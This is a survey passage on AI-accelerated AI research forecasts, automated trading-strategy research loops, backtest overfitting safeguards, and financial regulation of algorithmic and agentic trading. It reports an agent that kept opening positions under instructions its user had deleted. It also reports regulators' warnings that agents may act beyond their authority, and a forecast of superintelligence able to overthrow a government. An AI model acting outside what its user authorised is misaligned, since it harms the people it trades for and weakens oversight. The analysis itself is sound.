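3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about 10.

Cotra means uplift in the strongest sense, in which every researcher does everything ten times as fast.

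The first step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software. If that share was $s$, and overall progress is now $p$ times as fast, software must be improving $1 + (p-1)/s$ times as fast. With $p = 2$, Cotra's 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between a half and two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year. If software efficiency tripled each year over the same period, software's share was about 0.42, and it must now be improving 3.4 times as fast.

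Errors in METR's estimate matter more. The analysis that covered all developers gave a pace of 1.4, or about 1.3 from AI alone. With a software share of one half, a pace of 1.3 requires software to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to rise only about 2.6 times. The first step also assumes that Anthropic's index moves in line with effective compute. If some of the recent rise came from training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, there is less acceleration to explain.

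The second step is even more sensitive. In general the uplift is $r^{1/\alpha}$, if twice the overall effort gives twice the speed.

| Weight of labour ($\alpha$) | Uplift if software improves twice as fast | Uplift if it improves three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 27 |

One way to choose $\alpha$ is to look at spending, because a company that spends its money well will spend more on whatever helps more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests the bottom row. At that share, under the strict formula ($\rho = -1$), no uplift would be large enough to double the pace. So if AI did double the pace, labour must substitute for compute better than that formula allows.

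The third step is sound, but the size of the effect depends on $\beta$. In the simple model with $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, if software efficiency used to triple every year and has improved at twice that rate for six months, the necessary uplift rises from 4 to about 8.6. If software has improved at three times the old rate, the uplift rises from 9 to about 42. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits the low end of the range, or a world in which research gets harder more slowly.

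Cotra notes that the calculated figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This agreement gives the calculation some support, but METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind, and reasonable assumptions could have produced anything from 3 to 40.

An older estimate is a better check on the method. In the spring, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a labour uplift of 1.6 would speed up overall progress by about 1.2 times. Running Cotra's first two steps forwards from the same uplift gives a speed-up of between 1.13 and 1.18 times. The two methods nearly agree, so the large difference between the spring and autumn figures comes from different estimates of how much the models help. An uplift of several times seems likely if METR is right about the doubling, but a tenfold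 uplift is only one of many plausible values.

### The forecasts

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Todd instead extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Both calculations extend a recent trend, so neither is evidence that the trend will continue.

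Some forecasters have changed their views substantially within a few months. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but describes a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Others disagree sharply, including Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who discussed their forecasts in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his own forecast in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

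| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
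| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because these events differ. Erdil's median of 2040 is consistent with a 20 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows the companies down. The gap between 20 and over 50 per cent is still a real disagreement, mostly about how far software will improve on a fixed supply of chips.

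Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that, with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data, the loop would run through many orders of magnitude of improvement before fizzling out. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. After that, he expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly, because automated researchers would work on them. In terms of the simple model, Erdil expects $\alpha\lambda$ to fall below $\beta$ early, while Kokotajlo expects it to stay above $\beta$ for a long time. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which slightly favours Kokotajlo's view, but Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing at the time.

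### Work that is hard to verify

Patel's change of mind began with AI's progress in domains where answers are easy to check, and what that progress might imply for AI research. A lot of AI research resembles those domains, since experiments often produce a numerical result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones, and think most evaluations of self-improvement cover only the first kind. When they tested whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

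*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes that experiment in more detail. The researchers took questions from papers submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published, and gave agents the questions without the papers. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but didn't make good use of feedback, and they continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

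This is direct evidence on the part of research that benchmarks leave out, though Salvaggio and Kapoor and colleagues both rely on the same experiment. The experiment dates from the summer, before the current models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it. An agent that can't tell when to abandon an approach would be a poor replacement for researchers who can, but it could still speed up their work.

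Salvaggio objects more broadly to the "self" in self-improvement. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to the howl of a microphone next to its own speaker. The loop needs a signal from outside, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful.

The objection is strong against a single model improving in isolation. It is weaker against the process Burtsev describes, where a whole research organisation improves and its people, experiments and users provide plenty of outside signals. The point about copies still matters there, because a thousand researchers who think alike contribute much less than a thousand who think differently. In the simple model, this lowers $\lambda$, and with $\beta = 0.7$ growth stops speeding up once $\lambda$ falls to 0.7, even if compute is unlimited.

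Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI, and to set the pace of its effects on society. This is compatible with very fast progress inside a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. Slow institutions can still affect the research loop by limiting its supply of computing power. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

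### A test of diminishing returns

The next year should provide some evidence about how quickly research gets harder. In the simple model, with the same values as before, keeping software progress at twice its old rate for another year would require the labour uplift to rise from about 8.6 to about 40. If progress stays that fast with a much smaller rise in uplift and no faster growth in compute, research is getting harder more slowly than $\beta = 0.7$ implies, and the more aggressive forecasts become easier to believe. If the uplift rises that much and progress only holds steady, Erdil's doubts will look well founded.

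## Automated research on trading strategies

A higher score is unreliable evidence of improvement in research loops that design trading strategies, although forecasts of self-improving AI research usually assume that a higher score means a better system. These loops usually score a strategy with a backtest, which simulates it on past market data. When an edit raises that score, the strategy usually just fits the past data better by chance. In autoresearch, by contrast, an edit that lowers the model's error on new text has probably improved the model.

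Luck matters so much because real effects in markets are small. Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *MadEvolve* that a forecast explaining 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in returns between assets is meaningful. Data are also scarce. Nobody can rerun the 2022 market to average out the noise, as Karpathy could by training the same model five times. Old data lose value as companies, rules and traders change, and a pattern can disappear because people find it and trade on it.

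Traders usually summarise a backtest with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, stated per year. A fund tracking the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.85 from 2017 to 2025. A basic problem in backtesting is look-ahead, which means using information that was not available at the time of the trade. For example, a program might use a day's closing price to decide on a trade at noon that day. A single misaligned column of dates can cause this error.

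### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

A Sharpe ratio measured over $Y$ years has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{Y}$, which is 0.5 for four years. If a loop tries 1,000 strategies on four years of data, and every one has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best will score about 3.2 standard errors above zero, a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. That is nearly twice the S&P 500 figure. With ten years of data, the best would still show about 1.0.

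A researcher who tested one idea and got 1.6 would have good evidence for it. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, takes this difference into account. It starts by calculating the score that the best of $N$ worthless strategies should reach:

$$S_0 = \sigma\,\bigl[\,0.423\,z(1/N) + 0.577\,z(1/(eN))\,\bigr]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, $z(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and $e$ is about 2.718. With $N = 1000$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the threshold is 1.63. The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the winner's score, $S$, is above that threshold:

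$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S - S_0}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1 - gS + \tfrac{1}{4}(k-1)S^2}{T-1}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the standard error of the winner's score. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, usually per day, and $T$ is the number of periods. The skewness $g$ and kurtosis $k$ describe the shape of the return distribution. A strategy with many small gains and a few large losses has negative skewness, which lowers its result.

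A strategy usually needs a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 to pass. If returns are roughly normal, a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over four years gives a deflated ratio of about 0.77 when the strategy is the best of 1,000, and more than 0.999 when it is the only one anyone tried. The best of 1,000 would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.45 to pass. These calculations require an accurate count of the trials, which people rarely keep but an automated research loop can record.

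### A search that counts its own trials

In *What survives honest evaluation?* (August 2026), Gencay built a loop that keeps this count. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assembles each strategy from approved indicators and rules, none of which uses future data, and it can't write code. The agent searched for strategies on 453 large American stocks using prices from 2017 to 2021. Gencay then tested the winning strategy on prices from 2022 to 2025, with trading costs included.

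The search recorded 102 trials. The best strategy, which bet against recent price moves, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for simply holding the stocks. By then the threshold had risen to 1.21, and the deflated ratio was 0.86, so the strategy failed. In the test period its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It gained 4.7 per cent over four years, while holding the stocks gained 40.8 per cent. The Sharpe ratio of the best strategy from a similar search with Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

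Five shorter runs produced the same kind of strategy, based on jumps in volatility. These strategies returned 26 to 33 per cent in the test period, but none passed the correction, and all returned less than holding the stocks would have.

A good strategy can fail this test because the test needs many years of data. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data before its measured Sharpe ratio is two standard errors above zero. In another experiment, on 39 funds covering shares, bonds, gold and currencies, a well-documented momentum strategy gained 55 per cent over nine test years and still failed the test.

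Two passive portfolios did pass the final check there, which requires a 95 per cent interval for the test-period Sharpe ratio to exclude zero. Passing is therefore possible, though a rising market makes it easier for any strategy that simply holds shares. A portfolio with random weights made 23 per cent over those nine years, so a profit on new data is not proof of skill.

Gencay also deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the test period, and its deflated ratio was 1.00. The correction didn't catch the leak because it only tests whether luck could explain a score. Anybody would distrust a Sharpe ratio of 35, but a subtler leak could produce a believable ratio of 2, and the correction wouldn't catch that either.

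### AQuA and the sealed evaluator

An early version of AQuA, a system from Princeton and other institutions, had a subtle data leak (Guo, Huang and colleagues, *AQuA*, 2026). One agent wrote code for new features, and a second agent checked it for look-ahead. One feature divided the volume traded so far that day by the day's total volume. The total isn't known until trading ends, so the feature contained information from later in the day. The second agent approved it because the description sounded like a ratio of past volumes. The score was suspiciously high and did not hold up on a new split of the data, and a person then found the mistake.

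In the version of AQuA published in August 2026, agents can't write code of that kind. AQuA has two separate parts. One looks for formulas that predict cryptocurrency returns, and the other develops neural networks that predict American stock returns over the next thirty minutes. People fix the data splits, the features, the prediction targets and the evaluator before the search starts.

The agents write proposals in a restricted language. A formula might rank assets by the 20-day correlation between their returns and their trading volume, then subtract a ranking by volatility. Every permitted operation reads only present and past data, so no combination of them can use future data, provided the operations are programmed correctly and the data's timestamps are right. The agent in the other part edits a configuration file that sets the network's layers, loss function and optimiser.

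Guo and colleagues trained the stock models on 2010 to 2019, left out 2020 and tested on 2021 to 2025. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.084 with actual returns, compared with 0.061 for the strongest baseline. A strategy that used these predictions to buy stocks with high scores and bet against those with low scores had a Sharpe ratio of 2.15. Reducing positions in volatile periods raised the ratio to 2.50.

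The figure was about 2.0 under walk-forward testing, which chooses every setting using only data from before the test period, then moves forward and repeats. This figure is the best of the three to quote because it is the only one Guo and colleagues describe as free of hindsight.

Over five years, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 0.45, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a ratio of 2.0 if nobody used the test period to make choices. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this condition depends on the operators' discipline, since somebody with access to the data could have looked. They also report how each adjustment to the strategy changed its Sharpe ratio in the test period. If they kept the adjustments because of those results, they did use the test period to make choices.

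Trading costs are another concern. Nobody has traded the strategy live, and the simulation uses a cost of 0.02 per cent. Because the strategy relies on thirty-minute forecasts, it may trade so often that slightly higher costs would take much of the profit.

The paper's title calls these agents "recursively self-improving" because of a record of past experiments, which grows with each run and which the agents read before making new proposals. The language model and the evaluator stay the same. After one run, for example, the cryptocurrency part of the system recorded that price rebounds after a wave of forced selling tend to fail when buyers are not pushing the price up, and it gave similar ideas a higher priority in later runs.

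No comparison shows that the record improves later proposals. The combined cryptocurrency signal's correlation with returns rose to 0.190 over the run, but this is a validation score that was used to guide the search, and it would probably have risen with more search even without the record. Guo and colleagues say that a run on the same budget without the record would show how much the record contributes, but they did not do one.

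### A holdout that opens once

AQuA relies on people not to look at the test period. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, November 2026) has software enforce this. The program writes a permanent receipt before the final holdout opens, and the candidate can't have a second attempt even if the test crashes.

A language model fills in a short form with a time of day, a condition on earlier prices, and one of two types of option trade. The loop rejects near-duplicates of earlier ideas before testing them, so the trial count reflects distinct ideas. At most three candidates go on from discovery to validation. At each stage, a candidate must meet every requirement, including a profit after costs, a profit at higher costs, and a lower bound on average profit that stays above zero when the program resamples whole weeks.

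The most instructive candidate sold put credit spreads on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. These spreads act as insurance against a same-day fall in the fund. The gap between a spread's two strike prices, called its width, limits the seller's loss. The strategy traded on Mondays and Tuesdays when the premium was high enough.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan 2024 – Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 – Feb 2026 | Feb – Aug 2026 |
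| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Average profit per trade (% of width) | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

Zhang rejected the strategy because it lost money in one half of the holdout period, although it made money overall and passed eight of the nine checks. A loop that accepted any strategy with a validation score above 3 would have accepted it.

The fall in the Sharpe ratio from 3.34 to 0.26 is less conclusive than it looks. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so the holdout result is compatible with either a losing rule or a rather good one. The same error applies to the 3.34, which came from only 43 trades. The rule failed criteria fixed in advance, so Zhang was right to reject it, but it could still have a small real advantage.

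Zhang also reports every campaign the system has run, about two dozen in all, which is rare in this field. Most found nothing. Some of the failures passed checks that should have stopped them:

- Of 232 simple rules for trading funds on daily prices, four passed discovery. Some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. If opposite conditions both work, the condition is irrelevant, and these funds had simply gone up.
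- An overnight options strategy passed every validation check with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56 per cent of its payoff came from the index's own rise.
- One of 138 hypotheses about cryptocurrency prediction markets passed, but it used trading volume from the same period whose outcome it was predicting.

Traders call the return from the market's own movement beta, and any return beyond it alpha. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), another study from November, describes a similar problem. Zhang now subtracts the effect of the market's movement from the options strategies' returns and checks what is left.

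Two findings survived. Stocks with a large share of trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse over the following days, and stocks that fell most on days of market-wide crashes tended to recover. The second came from a campaign designed to test whether sharp moves in single stocks continue, so it needs a fresh test. Zhang presents both as research findings, not strategies.

The one-use rule has a gap because it marks the holdout as used for one candidate, while several campaigns cover the same dates on closely related funds. Zhang noticed, for instance, that options on QQQ and on an S&P 500 fund had the same worst weeks. Receipts don't prevent a person who has seen one result for a period from knowing something about that period when designing the next campaign.

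### Three more systems compared

Published results outside these three studies tend to look better and to come from shorter test periods. *AutoScientist-Quant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop from Google and Cambridge that finds signals for ranking stocks, selects among them and tunes the model that uses them. The team found two look-ahead errors in evaluation code that earlier systems had also used. One was calculating scores over the whole sample, including the test period, and the other was scoring models on their own training data.

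Li and colleagues fixed the code, separated the period that guides the search from the test period, and reran two earlier agents. Both now lagged the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, by 0.2 to 2.3 per cent a year after costs. AutoScientist-Quant beat it by 1.8 to 3.5 per cent. On American stocks the returns look much larger, up to 28.9 per cent a year, but there they don't subtract the index's rise.

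*EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing its own improvement process. Its inner loop breeds formulas, and its outer loop looks for signs of overfitting and changes the rules of the next search. One of the outer loop's checks repeats the whole search on shuffled data with the same budget. If none of 99 such searches matches the real one, luck alone would produce a result that good only about 1 per cent of the time.

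MadEvolve uses language models to rewrite the code of a Bitcoin trading system. The best version raised the system's Sharpe ratio on 2025 data from 3.82 to 5.65. The table compares all six systems. The ratios for AutoScientist-Quant and EvoQuantLab are information ratios, which resemble the Sharpe ratio but use returns relative to a benchmark. The errors are rough estimates based on the length of the test period.

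| System | Main safeguard | Test period | Yearly ratio in test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Restricted language, sealed evaluator | 5 years | 2.0 (walk-forward) | 0.45 |
| *Hard to Fool*, QQQ rule | Holdout that opens once | 6 months | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| Gencay's 102-trial search | Correction for every recorded trial | 4 years | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| AutoScientist-Quant, CSI 300 | Separate feedback period, repaired code | 3 years | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.6 |
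| EvoQuantLab, stocks | Searches on shuffled data, rules frozen within a cycle | 3.5 months | 1.61 in both markets | 1.9 |
| EvoQuantLab, cryptocurrency | The same | 10 weeks | 3.71 | 2.3 |
| MadEvolve | Separate test year, limit on adjustable settings | 9 months | 5.65 | 1.1 |

AutoScientist-Quant's lead over the index is within one standard error. Li and colleagues average three runs, but all three trade through the same three years, so averaging doesn't remove the effect of market luck. EvoQuantLab's headline return of 18.34 per cent a year on Chinese stocks is an annualised figure, and the actual gain was 5.31 per cent. Its cryptocurrency ratio was 3.71 with the outer loop and 0.75 without it. That would be an impressive effect for a changing research procedure, but ten weeks of data from one market can't establish it.

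In MadEvolve, by contrast, the simulator seems to overstate performance. The starting strategy, a simple forecast from three moving averages, already has a test Sharpe ratio of 3.82. The simulator fills orders completely at the requested price whenever the market trades through it, and the price data combine several exchanges, so nobody could trade at exactly those prices. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge this and don't expect the results to transfer directly to live trading.

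They also argue that the gains can't come from a lucky search, because the test profit is 45 standard deviations above the baseline's. That calculation uses the volatility of the baseline, which traded far less. With the evolved strategy's own volatility, the figure is closer to 5. They did check whether trading more explained the extra profit, and found that the evolved strategies made 1.2 to 2.9 times what larger trades alone would have earned. Even so, a search can find a pattern that is real in the simulator but does not exist in the market.

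In one of their experiments, the loop evolved a forecaster that made 2.5 times the baseline's profit on validation data but only 0.59 times the baseline's profit on test data. After the researchers retuned eight trading settings for each forecaster, the evolved one made 1.55 times the baseline's test profit, but its Sharpe ratio was no higher and its worst loss from a peak was five times as large.

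### What the language model already knows

These safeguards control the data a loop passes to the agent, but they can't remove what a language model learned in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. The training data of a later model probably includes both the announcement and reports of the surge, so in a backtest the model can recall how the shares reacted instead of predicting it.

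Walk-forward testing doesn't prevent a model from recalling past market data, because the same model was trained on text about every period in the test. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites work in which models recalled exact index levels from before their training cutoff and none from after it. It also cites *Profit Mirage*, in which the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51 to 62 per cent after the cutoff. Changes in the market could explain some of that fall.

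A cleaner test compares models with different cutoffs on the same period. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this for models that score company news. Extending the training data past the test date raised the Sharpe ratio of one model's portfolio from 3.20 to 3.65, a much smaller effect. A further study in the survey found that hiding company names improved returns, because general knowledge about a company interfered with the model's predictions more than memory helped them. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, recommends withholding names and dates as one of its controls.

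Memory probably matters less in a loop where the model only proposes formulas, but a model trained on text about a long rally in technology shares may still propose formulas that would have profited from it. In Gencay's study, the strategies failed even though much of the test period came before the release of GPT-4.1, so whatever the model had memorized was not enough to make them succeed.

The surest remedy is to test only on data from after the model's training, as EvoQuantLab's mid-2026 tests may have done. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so such tests are nearly always short, which makes their error large.

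### What live trading adds

Live trading rules out look-ahead, since nobody has seen tomorrow's prices. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two fleets of trading agents that their company ran in 2026. The agents carried out strategies that users described, so the study doesn't test loops that design strategies, but it does show what happens when agents try to turn a plausible plan into a profit.

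The first fleet traded real money in 12 joke cryptocurrencies for three weeks, with a fee of 2.3 per cent on every trade. Of its 3,505 accounts, 16.2 per cent finished in profit. The second fleet, which had more than 500 agents over its lifetime, traded cryptocurrency futures at live prices from June to August, mostly with pretend money. It lost \$217,000 in its first seven weeks, and would have lost \$148,000 even without fees. The simulated trades left out some real costs, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

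Barton and colleagues compared the second fleet with ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents made money on 41 per cent of completed trades, against 50 per cent for the people. The comparison covers four days and only 353 agent trades, and trades on the same day tend to win or lose together, so the nine-point gap could be chance. Over a week, 15 per cent of active agents were ahead, compared with 53 per cent of people. That gap is larger, but it still comes from only one week.

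A stronger model might not have helped. In a replay of 416 market situations, three models made decisions of indistinguishable quality, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-plus. The biggest measured improvement, 0.39 percentage points per position, came from a fixed rule that closed each position after a set gain or loss, but this was not enough to make the fleet profitable.

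The agents' memory was sometimes harmful. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that its user had deleted, and was still citing them three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often also tended to earn less, though losing money may have prompted them to write more. This is another reason to compare AQuA with a version that keeps no record, since notes from earlier rounds can mislead as well as help.

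Live results are also very noisy. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents fifteen minutes apart, one made \$21 and the other lost \$88. In another pair, one made \$17 and the other lost \$38. Many of the differences people try to measure between agents are smaller than these gaps. Only more trading days can average out this noise, and a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good, needs about four years of trading to reach two standard errors above zero.

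## Supervising automated strategy design in finance

Funds that use AI to choose their trades manage very little of the hedge fund industry's money. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a digest of a working paper by three economists, puts these funds' assets at about \$12 billion in 2024. Their share of American hedge fund assets was between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent from 2022 to 2024, up from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent for most of the previous decade. The economists counted a fund only if it described using AI for prediction and trading signals. The count includes funds whose staff designed the machine learning models themselves, so funds that trade on strategies from a research loop probably had a much smaller share.

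Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month, but they had no measurable lead after that. A fund whose advantage is fading has a reason to search for new strategies faster, and an automated research loop makes that easy.

Firms generally say that people still make the final decisions. At Bridgewater, according to Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, portfolio managers must sign off on any trade the firm's system suggests. Man Group's AlphaGPT drafts the reasons for trades and looks for anomalies in data. Hedgeweek reports that new firms built around AI agents also leave final investment decisions to human managers. But a manager can approve a trade without knowing how an automated loop found the signal behind it, or how many other signals it tried first.

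A firm is responsible for the strategies it trades on, even if no person designed them. American and European regulators both hold firms responsible for algorithms they buy from others, and nothing in their rules suggests an exception for algorithms written by a machine. The rules differ in whether they also require a named person to be responsible for the strategy, and in how much of the research process they cover.

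### Model risk at banks

American bank regulators used SR 11-7 as their guidance on model risk from 2011 until April 2026, when they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Under this guidance, banks should normally validate a model before using it, by examining its design and comparing its output with real outcomes, and then keep monitoring it. They should also have it challenged by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed.

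A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but traditional quantitative models are still covered. The guidance therefore doesn't cover an agent that invents a trading signal, though it probably covers the signal itself. This split is awkward because a validator can't judge a signal's backtest without knowing how many other signals the agent tried. The validation section doesn't call for that number, though a careful validator could request it.

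The guidance also doesn't define what counts as a new model or a material change. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often the model changes, but a bank whose loop makes 200 edits a week can decide for itself whether it has one model or 200. The guidance isn't enforceable, so regulators can't criticize a bad decision on the basis of the guidance alone, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than \$30 billion in assets and doesn't cover hedge funds.

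### Limits on orders, and people who must register

The market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. It doesn't regulate how trading strategies are designed. The broker must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. Only the broker may control the financial limits, so a hedge fund that trades through it can't loosen them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on this.

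This rule imposes no duty when a strategy changes. A loop could rewrite a strategy hundreds of times a week, and the same limits would apply to every order from every version. That makes the rule hard to evade by changing strategies quickly, but it won't stop a worthless strategy that loses money slowly through small, ordinary orders.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, pays more attention to development. Its *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015) advises firms to supervise every stage of building an algorithm. Among other things, it suggests that firms track code changes, have someone other than the developers run the tests, start new strategies in a small pilot, and be able to switch them off quickly. It also suggests keeping a plain description of each strategy, so that compliance staff don't have to start by reading the code.

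FINRA also requires an exam and registration as a securities trader for anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares (*SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*). A significant modification is generally any code change that affects the strategy's logic and functioning. Switching to a different data supplier usually doesn't count, but switching the benchmark index does.

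Most of the edits a loop makes to a strategy would count, and an agent can't take the exam. In the closest case in the notice, a firm hires an outside developer to build an algorithm, and the employee who directs the developer must register. The employee who sets a loop's goal and limits is in much the same position. But FINRA wanted someone who understands both the strategy and its code well enough to judge whether it meets the firm's aims and complies with the law. One person can do that for a new strategy every month, but not for hundreds of versions a week.

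The registration rule doesn't cover a system that only produces trading ideas and can't send orders. A firm can therefore keep the research loop outside the rule by separating it from the trading system, though a strategy is covered once it generates orders.

### Testing and authorisation in Europe

The European Union has the most detailed rules of the four, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Before an investment firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm away from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must set limits in advance on positions, orders, and the number of instruments and trading venues. For every material change, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

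Each year the firm's risk staff must validate its algorithms and controls. The validation includes stress tests at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client.

RTS 6 doesn't define a material change. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, defines it in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Examples include changing how the algorithm decides on price, timing or quantity, and retraining a machine learning component. By this definition, nearly every useful edit an automated research loop makes is material.

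ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a loop makes 100 edits and each increases the average position by 1 per cent. No single edit looks important, but the average position ends up 2.7 times as large. A firm that compares each version only with the previous one will miss the cumulative change, so it should also compare each version with the last one a person approved.

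RTS 6 slows changes to live trading but doesn't limit how fast the loop can search, because edits that stay in the test environment don't need authorisation. The review burden therefore depends on how often the firm updates its live strategy. Suppose a loop tries 300 edits a week and a proper review takes three hours. If the firm deploys only the best version each Friday, it needs one review. If it deploys 15 accepted edits separately, it needs 45 hours of review, and if every edit goes live, it needs 900 hours, or more than 22 full-time reviewers.

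The required tests check whether an algorithm behaves as intended, obeys the rules and avoids disrupting the market, but not whether its backtested profit is real. Firms therefore decide for themselves whether to use sealed evaluators and one-use holdouts.

### What regulators said about agents in 2026

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, that their reasoning may be hard to audit, and that a badly designed reward may lead them to harm investors or markets. FINRA suggests that firms consider logging what agents do, restricting their access and deciding where a person must step in. It did not propose new rules, since its existing ones apply to any technology.

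ESMA wants firms to account for the risks of AI-generated signals when they set order limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

American bank regulators are still gathering information about how banks use AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced plans to formally request information about that use, including the use of agents. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's expectation that banks "may consider expanding" agentic AI to material financial decisions. The Financial Express' June article *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites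 unnamed sources who said that regulators were questioning banks but not yet prescribing anything. Banks may therefore soon be using agents for important decisions while the main guidance on model risk excludes agents.

### Many loops, the same trade

A backtest takes past prices as given, so it can't show what happens when many firms make the same trade at once. Sury reports that Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, presented research on this risk to European regulators in June 2025. In that research, trading agents built on similar language models reacted alike to similar market signals, which could create risks for the whole market. Research loops might converge in the same way. When Gencay ran five short searches with the same model and data, all five produced the same kind of strategy.

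*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced ordinary trading algorithms in simulated markets with language model agents of varying ability. More capable models acted more alike. The agents could make the market more stable, but that benefit disappeared when they all had the same information. If that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one with traders acting at random.

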